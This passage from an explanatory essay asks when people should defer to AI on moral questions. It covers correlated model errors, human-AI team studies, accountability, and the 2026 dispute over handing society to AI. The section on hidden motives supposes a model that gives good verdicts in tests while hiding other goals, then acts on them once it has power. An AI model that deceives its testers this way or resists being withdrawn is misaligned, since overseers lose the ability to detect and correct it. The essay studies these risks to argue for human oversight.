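In the second row, something misleading fools all five people in 10 per cent of cases. In the other cases, each person errs independently about 11 per cent of the time, so each person's overall error rate is still 20 per cent. The group is now slightly worse than the model. They perform equally well when about 8.5 per cent of cases fool everybody.

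Real models are closer to the last row than to the third. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models an unchanged post again, the models departed from their usual verdict only about 1 to 5 per cent of the time, so a model whose usual verdict is wrong will nearly always repeat it. Changing the question may help more than repeating it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's estimates, but the benefit increased when the person had to reconsider from a different premise.

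A model may also have already gained much of the benefit of a crowd from its training. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) trained models on artificial experts who each knew only part of the facts. With 100 experts who each knew a fifth of the facts, a model could answer more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the experts who knew an answer agreed on it while the others made different mistakes. Asking such a model again can't remove mistakes that most of the experts shared.

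Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. This may get worse as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more similar errors.

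Those are factual questions, but models can also lean the same way on normative ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared how people and models identified anti-immigrant content on TikTok. On material about border control, every version of the models flagged more than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. We can't assume the people were right, but a vote among those models would not have revealed that people disagreed with them.

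*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent judges, and on which models and questions we compare. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, many people will choose it too. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) notes that a human crowd's advantage over one randomly chosen forecaster is often modest. People also share some moral biases. For example, if options are described by how many people will "die", the members of a committee will tend to lean towards the gamble together, even if they are all philosophers.

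Five people at 30 dollars each also cost 149 dollars more than the model. Even if they vote independently, they lower the error rate by 4.2 points, so they are worth hiring only if an error costs more than about 3,500 dollars. An error by a kidney committee easily costs more than that. It is harder to know whether the committee's members would make different mistakes, which is a reason to choose people with different backgrounds and have them vote before they talk.

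### Deferring to a better judge

Suppose tests show that a model judges some kind of case better than you do, and it disagrees with you about one such case. Deferring means adopting its verdict because the model gave it, without working through the reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange compares two accounts of when deferring is rational.

Under preemptionism, the better judge's verdict replaces your own reasons. Its argument is that if the model is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always following it rather than mixing in your own opinion. Under the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, the verdict is a strong reason that you add to those you already have. He worries that people will assume a successful AI has considered everything they know, and that a doctor who drops her own reasons for an unexplained output will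 end up with a verdict she doesn't understand.

A calculation shows where the two accounts part. If there are two options, you and the model err independently, and your accuracies are $a_H$ and $a_M$, the chance that the model is right when you disagree is

$$\frac{a_M(1-a_H)}{a_M(1-a_H)+(1-a_M)a_H}$$

| Your accuracy | Model's accuracy | Chance the model is right when you disagree |
|---|---|---|
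| 80% | 90% | 69% |
| 95%, because you know this kind of case well | 90% | 32% |
| 80% | Either 90% or 50%, equally likely | 37% |

In the first row, you should adopt the model's verdict on both accounts. But under preemptionism you would be 90 per cent confident in it, while under the total evidence view you would be only 69 per cent confident, because you are fairly reliable yourself and you disagree. That difference matters if you are about to do something irreversible and could still get a second opinion. In the second row, you know something that makes you more reliable than usual, and you should keep your own verdict. The total evidence view seems right about both cases.

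Only the last row matters for values. The model may be excellent or no better than a coin toss, and that doubt is enough to make your own verdict more likely to be right. People with different values will also estimate the model's accuracy differently. Someone who shares the model's moral outlook may put it at 90 per cent, while someone who thinks it gives too much weight to rules may put it at 50. Both can apply the formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions about whether to defer. Preemptionism doesn't settle their disagreement, because it applies only once you have recognised the model as the better judge, which is what they dispute.

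If you settle the dispute by checking the model's past verdicts against your own moral views, you will trust only models that agree with you and have no use for one that could correct you. But people with opposed values still agree on some clear cases, and a judge who often gets those wrong deserves less trust on the others. Patrick Hurley, quoted in Jennifer Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), therefore goes too far when he includes morality among the areas in which "practically no one can be considered an authority" because people disagree so much. A good record on the clear cases is weaker evidence, since a judge may handle them all well and still weigh close ones badly.

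Lange argues that a user should defer to an AI system unless at least one of four conditions holds: the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, the system has a known bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider. On a contested moral question, at least one nearly always holds. Nobody has validated models on close kidney cases, some models are biased towards "no" or towards inaction, and thoughtful people disagree. So on his account, people should consult models on such questions but not defer to them. They could defer on narrower matters that models have proved good at, such as whether a file meets a legal requirement.

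Lange's view still has a practical weakness. It requires people to combine the model's verdict with their own reasons, and they may do this badly. If they do, the preemptionist is right that they would have done better by just following the model.

### What happens when people and AI decide together?

Experiments suggest that people often combine their own judgments with AI's badly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Teams did better than people alone (Hedges' $g$ = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g$ = −0.23). Hedges' $g$ is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

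The average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both ($g$ = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by itself ($g$ = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection found both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
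| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it don't. If so, letting a human make the final decision works best while humans still have the advantage, and begins to do harm as they lose it.

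The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again beat people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two working alone ($g$ = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, since most studies never tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This only weakly supports dividing a decision into stages, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

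Human-AI teams sometimes do better than an AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz players who could consult two AIs got 81.7 per cent of questions right, although they knew little more than a third of the answers themselves. Picking the better AI with hindsight would have got about three quarters right. Only 7.7 per cent of the final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so the players contributed mainly by choosing between them. They could often recognise a correct answer they hadn't thought of, but it isn't clear that people can do this with moral verdicts.

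Comparing a team with the better of its two members is also a little unfair, because a hospital may not know whether its doctors or its model judges organ cases better. In that case, a team that performs somewhere between the two at least protects the hospital from choosing the worse one.

Few of these experiments involve value judgments, but one in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its 232 participants judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and were shown the opinion of one demographic group of raters. With only that help, their answers matched the majority of a larger pool of raters 49.8 per cent of the time. This rose to 60.9 per cent when a model also pointed out cues that the group tended to miss. When participants got a strong model's verdict instead of the cues, it was 48.2 per cent, even though the verdict carried more useful information.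 The cues may have improved agreement with the majority rather than judgment, but the result is still some evidence that people make better use of considerations than of bare verdicts.

The considerations an AI presents can also sway people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations on 18 moral dilemmas influenced people about as much as social pressure did when the recommendations came with reasons, and less when they didn't. Lyu and colleagues' rule-based chatbot made people more deontological and lowered their utilitarian scores by 0.75 standard deviations compared with a control group. That chatbot argued for a position rather than listing considerations neutrally, but a list that puts all the rules first might have a similar, milder effect.

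*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) had groups discuss moral questions with an AI teammate. A supportive teammate raised the groups' reasoning scores from 0.76 to 0.86, while a contrarian one made no difference. The scores reflect whether people backed up their claims, so they don't show that the groups reached better conclusions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) finds that neither AI nor human advice changed how generously people behaved when real incentives were at stake. People's answers to a dilemma after talking to a chatbot may therefore overstate how much it changes their behavior.

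### Three ways to divide the work

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI lists the considerations and a person weighs them. This uses models for something they do well and leaves out the AI's verdict, which didn't help people in the toxicity experiment. The main danger is that the person weighs only what is on the list. Writing down a few considerations before seeing the AI's list would help, and so would varying the order of that list.

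A hospital could instead have a person and a model reach verdicts independently and send disagreements to a reviewer. Suppose all three err 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the person and the model disagree in 18 per cent of cases and are both wrong in 1 per cent. The reviewer settles a tenth of the disagreements wrongly, which adds 1.8 per cent, so the final error rate is 2.8 per cent. If the person and the model share half their errors, they are both wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the final rate is 6 per cent. Five-sixths of those errors are in cases that nobody reviews, because the two agreed. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) also treats the correlation between human and machine errors as one of the conditions that determine whether a team can beat its members.

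The cheapest arrangement is to let the AI decide and allow appeals. This works only if people harmed by mistakes appeal, and many won't. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases. If a model wrongly ruled against 10 per cent of defendants and 6 per cent of those appealed successfully, the error rate would fall only to 9.4 per cent. People who benefit from a mistake have no reason to appeal. An office that uses this arrangement therefore also needs to check a random sample of decisions.

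Specific test results should move an office from one arrangement to another.

| Current arrangement | Result | Move to |
|---|---|---|
| AI lists, person weighs | On new, messy cases that people with opposed values all find clear, the model errs no more often than the current decision makers | Independent verdicts |
| Independent verdicts | Blind reviewers side with the model at least as often as with the person in every major type of case, checks of agreed verdicts find few errors, and someone can reverse a mistake in time | AI decides, with appeal |
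| AI decides, with appeal | Random checks find more errors than the allocation rule can justify, one group does worse for no good reason, or the developer replaces the model | Independent verdicts |
| Independent verdicts | Blind reviewers clearly side with the person more often | AI lists, person weighs |

A simple way to compare the judges is to count how often reviewers side with each one when they disagree. In a choice between two options, exactly one judge is right in each disagreement (if there is a right answer), so whoever is right in more of their disagreements makes fewer errors overall. But this count misses errors that both judges make, so someone must also check a sample of the cases where they agreed. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce a sample with none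 less than one time in twenty. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) shows how to get more from a limited budget for checks by spending more of it on important tasks where the model is less predictable. In one test, this matched the precision of evenly spread checks with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human labels.

The same hospital could use all three arrangements. A model might allocate appointment times with a right of appeal, since a bad slot is easy to change. For kidneys, even a model with an excellent record should probably work alongside a person who judges independently, because a second judgment is a small burden compared with an irreversible error. If the reviewers' decisions depend on whether they are utilitarians or defenders of strict rules, the count depends on who chose the reviewers and gives the hospital no reason to grant the model more or less authority.

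## Which reasons for human control do not depend on humans judging better?

If both utilitarian reviewers and reviewers who defend strict rules sided with the model in most of its disagreements with the kidney committee, the committee could no longer defend its role by claiming to judge better. It could still argue that patients never agreed to let a machine choose, that somebody has to answer for mistakes, or that nobody knows what the machine would do with more power. None of these arguments depends on humans being better judges, but most of them support human control over the system rather than a human decision in every case.

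### Consent and legitimacy

Better judgment doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide, as Estlund argues. On most democratic accounts, that right comes from the people who have to live with the decisions, and they should have a say in who decides and be able to replace anyone who decides badly. If patient B loses the kidney under a rule that elected representatives adopted in public, B's side had a chance to argue against the rule and lost. B had no such chance if a software company adopted the rule in private, even if the company's rule is better.

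But a decision can be legitimate without a human making it. In the United States, a computer already ranks the candidates for a donated kidney using a formula based on waiting time and other factors. Doctors and patients help to write the formula, and the public can comment on changes. This process makes the ranking legitimate, and a legislature could in principle authorise a language model in the same way.

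If a law let a model allocate kidneys instead of a formula, it would be harder to know what the legislature had authorised. Anyone can read a formula, but nobody can tell from a model's parameters how it will weigh a six-year wait. The developer can also retrain the model. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls people's relationships with chatbots "layered" because the company that provides the chatbot shapes them too. OpenAI, for example, writes the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and sets boundaries that developers and users can't cross, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The law would therefore have to fix the model's version and require public approval for any change, so that the company couldn't change the allocation rule on its own.

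### Someone to answer for mistakes

If a committee wrongly refuses patient A, A's family can demand an explanation, seek compensation and call for the members to resign. A model can give an explanation, though perhaps not the true one, and its developer can pay damages. But a model can't resign in disgrace, and it isn't clear what punishing it would achieve.

Having a hospital doctor sign every AI verdict provides accountability only if the doctor could realistically have decided otherwise. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor with ninety seconds to approve each kidney decision would be in that position.

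When a model judges badly, it makes sense to blame the people who chose it, set its limits and could have withdrawn it. We hold a hospital director responsible for a laboratory that keeps misreading blood tests, but we don't expect her to read the tests herself. Accountability therefore requires people with real power over the system, but they don't usually need to make the judgments. Criminal trials may be an exception, because a court that convicts someone also condemns them on behalf of the community, and a machine may not be able to do that.

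### Acting rightly on trust

Some decisions belong to a person because they shape that person's own life. Even if a model correctly predicted that somebody would be happier divorced, it shouldn't file for divorce on their behalf. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Despain Zhou (2026) describes his dismay at a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written, and at a friend who spent a couple of days prompting Claude and set a world record in a Pokémon game he had never run. The slides may have been good, and the record was real, but much of what each person would have contributed was missing. Authorship of one's own life gives patient A a strong reason to decide whether to accept a risky kidney, but it gives the committee no reason to keep choosing between A and B, since neither life is the committee's own.

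The committee might have a different worry about following the model, which philosophers discuss as moral deference. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why it seems odd to take someone's word on a purely moral question. The hospital director can simply believe a doctor who tells her that a kidney will last fifteen years. But suppose she knows all the facts about both patients and believes that A should get the kidney only because a friend said so. Most people find that strange. McGrath argues that this should puzzle anyone who believes in moral facts, because some people presumably know those facts better than others, and we readily defer to doctors because they know more about medicine.

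In later work, McGrath suggests that part of the explanation is that we can't independently check a moral adviser's record. We eventually learn whether a transplanted kidney lasted, but we have no comparable way to find out whether the right patient got it. That is a good reason to be careful with today's models, but it doesn't apply here because we are assuming that the model has proved to be the better judge.

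Alison Hills gives a reason that would apply even if AI judged better. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she argues that people should aim at moral understanding, not just true moral beliefs. Someone who understands why a verdict is right can explain it in their own words and reach the right verdict in a similar case. If the director picks A only because the model said so, she may know that A should get the kidney, but she can't say whether that would change if A had waited two years instead of six. She also isn't acting on the reason that makes her choice right, so on Hills's view the choice lacks moral worth.

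In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch accepts that something is missing from moral deference but doesn't think this justifies refusing to defer. He argues that a person who follows their own judgment while knowing that another's is more reliable increases the risk of wronging somebody. If they do it for the sake of their own understanding, they put their moral development ahead of the people who will suffer from their mistakes. Patient A wants the right decision and gains little if the director works it out for herself.

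So acting rightly on trust does lack something that taking a doctor's word doesn't. A patient who takes an antibiotic without understanding it still gets well, which was the point. But part of the point of acting morally is to respond to other people for the right reasons, and someone who merely follows a verdict doesn't fully do that. Enoch is still right that the burden would fall on others. It would be unfair to make kidney patients worse off so that the director can gain the understanding she lacks. Her understanding should count for more in decisions that mainly concern her, such as whether to forgive her sister.

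Understanding also has practical uses. A director who understands the reasons for a decision can explain it to B's family and may notice when the model makes a mistake. She can ask the model for its reasons and think them through. Hills would regard this as taking advice rather than deferring. But the director may mistake being persuaded for understanding, as the people in the clipboard experiment mistook a reversed answer for their own.

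### How often do people hand over moral judgments?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured how often users let a chatbot judge for them. The researchers, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used language models as raters, partly to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale.

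| Rating | What the user does with value judgments |
|---|---|
| None | Gets help clarifying their own values |
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps authority |
| Moderate | Regularly has the AI judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 severe cases a day. The study also rated how much conversations could distort users' beliefs about reality and how much users delegated actions that depend on their values. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level on one of the three measures, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

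The overall rate is low partly because about 40 per cent of the conversations were about software, where few people ask for moral guidance. If one conversation in 50 raised a moral question, an overall rate of one in 2,000 would mean that people handed over their judgment in one of every 40 such conversations.

These figures measure only the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message that Claude had written for them ("It wasn't me" was a typical phrase). They found such signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations. They found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own, but this is weak reassurance, because a person who has adopted a chatbot's values is unlikely to complain. Similarly, someone who regrets a decision may never return to the conversation to say so.

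The ratings are also uncertain. More than 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The figure therefore can't show that the study counted severe cases correctly. And because the researchers analysed conversations one at a time, if somebody asks Claude one moral question every morning in a new chat, those chats might never be rated above mild.

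Users who gave feedback were more likely than usual to approve of conversations with at least moderate potential for these harms. This may reflect flattery, or people may want someone else to decide. Among conversations with feedback, the share with such potential seems to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Sharma and colleagues object to deference when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. They don't think deferring is always bad, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to let others lead.

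A sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars hasn't lost control of anything important, but losing moral judgment is different if people need it to recognise that a model has gone wrong. The best-known evidence that relying on AI can erode a professional skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to spot growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. No comparable study seems to have measured whether people who consult chatbots become worse at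 moral judgment.

### Good verdicts and hidden motives

Knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust report that 60 per cent of the ethicists they surveyed called regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a share not detectably lower than that of the other professors.

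A model might give excellent verdicts in tests and pursue other goals once it had power. Comparing its verdicts with people's can't rule this out. Better moral judgment could even make the problem harder to detect, because a model that can predict what a good judge would choose can also predict what its testers hope to see. People hide their motives too, but a dishonest committee member affects decisions in only one hospital, while copies of a single model could decide for every hospital in a country.

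It therefore matters a great deal whether people can take the power back. Suppose letting a model decide gains one unit of benefit a year if its motives are good and costs 60 a year if they are bad, and there is a 2 per cent chance that they are bad. If people can detect bad motives and withdraw the model after a year, the expected result over 50 years is

$$0.98\times 50-0.02\times 60=47.8$$

If they can never withdraw it, the expected result is

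$$0.98\times 50-0.02\times 60\times 50=-11$$

The model is equally good in both cases, and only the power to reverse the decision makes handing over control worthwhile. People might misuse that power by dismissing a good model. But even if they ended every good arrangement after 25 years, the expected result would be 23.3, still far better than that of a permanent transfer.

The calculation assumes that people would notice a model's bad motives within a year, but a model good at hiding them might go undetected for longer. People would also need someone who could still do the model's work. If no doctor had allocated a kidney for twenty years, the hospital might have a legal right to stop using the model but no practical way to do so.

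Anthropic makes a similar argument in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It asks Claude, during the current period of AI development, to give higher priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight than to its broader ethical judgment. Claude may object, or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction. Anthropic asks for this because its training methods are imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. It concedes that Claude might sometimes be right that resisting humans would be good, and might even be justifiably confident of it. But people don't have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have, which is a reason for human control even if Claude is the better judge.

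The constitution also argues against complete obedience. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and some soldiers and officials have refused. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that protection, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures too. Human control therefore protects the public only if the humans in control are themselves subject to checks.

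OpenAI's position on oversight is close to Anthropic's. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the version of 29 October 2026, asks for models that use good judgment where instructions run out "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the new Spec includes a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or shut down a model. It also makes human agency one of five core values, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version much like the old one on the whole, but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Both companies' documents state what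 the developers want and are not evidence of how a model would behave if it had a chance to resist.

### The case for handing over more

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), an early proposal for improving people's moral decisions while leaving the decisions to them, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu describe a program that would learn a user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and advise on which option fits those principles best. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everyone the same verdict, the program would base its advice on the user's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would increase people's autonomy, because ignorance, bias and haste often keep people from living by their own principles.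 For instance, someone who wants to avoid clothes made with forced labour can't investigate every factory.

This addresses much of the worry about authorship, since the standards remain the user's own. But many people don't have settled principles for a program to learn, and Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the adviser could change a user's principles while discussing them. An adviser that accepted any principles would also help cruel people act on theirs more efficiently.

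The argument for going further starts from the harm that humans do when they decide badly. Mills reports that supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, insisting on driving gets people killed. The same applies to committees that allocate kidneys. Suppose a country allocates 10,000 a year, and its committees choose the wrong patient 8 per cent of the time and a model 5 per cent. Keeping the committees would then wrong 300 more patients every year, none of whom agreed to be harmed for the sake of human control.

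Human committees can do this sort of harm even when they represent the community. In the early 1960s, a panel of seven, mostly laypeople, decided which patients in Seattle would get scarce places on kidney dialysis. Shana Alexander described their work in the 1962 *Life* article *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies*. The panel considered patients' income, occupation and even churchgoing. Its members were human, took the work seriously and could explain their decisions, but patients could still be disadvantaged for being poor or not going to church.

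People with different values agree that car crashes are bad, but they disagree about which kidney patients are victims. That disagreement would normally weaken the comparison with cars, but here we are supposing that all camps prefer the model's verdicts. If they do, the 300 patients really are victims of having a person reach every verdict. Letting the public set the rules and dismiss the model doesn't harm them, so the argument is much stronger against human verdicts than against human oversight.

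Some advocates would give up oversight too. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, uses "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if the people who built it had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what they would want it to. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent.

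Her first objection is to Alexander's condition, and her second would apply even if that condition were met. Alexander could answer that a perfectly benevolent AI would know how much people value governing themselves, and would leave them plenty to decide. But they would govern themselves only as long as the AI allowed. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave of a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On his view, a benevolent AI with permanent power would take away people's freedom even if it never gave an order. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go will find this unpersuasive, and no test of moral judgment could settle the disagreement.

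### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about the same question in November 2026. Mills reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

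Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reports. In reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

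Observers disagree about whether Amodei's reply was candid. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for handover and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

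Amodei's distinction between governing society and completing a task reconciles most of the remarks. Driving a car is a task, even though it is dangerous. The distinction helps less with the economy he imagined in 2024, because deciding who gets what is a task that governments exist to do. Allocating kidneys is a smaller example. A model could do the task well, but the public would still need the power to change the rule and dismiss the model.

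OpenAI went further on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose that the limits change over time and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company that had none. But limits that keep moving won't constrain developers unless someone else decides when they move.

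A handover could also happen without anyone choosing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that many people in the industry expect machines to displace humans in running society because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the companies that reject handover have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence. A hospital could drift in the same direction. If approving the model's choice takes a committee one minute and overruling it takes an hour of paperwork, the committee may end up approving everything, and patients will have lost human control without voting on it.
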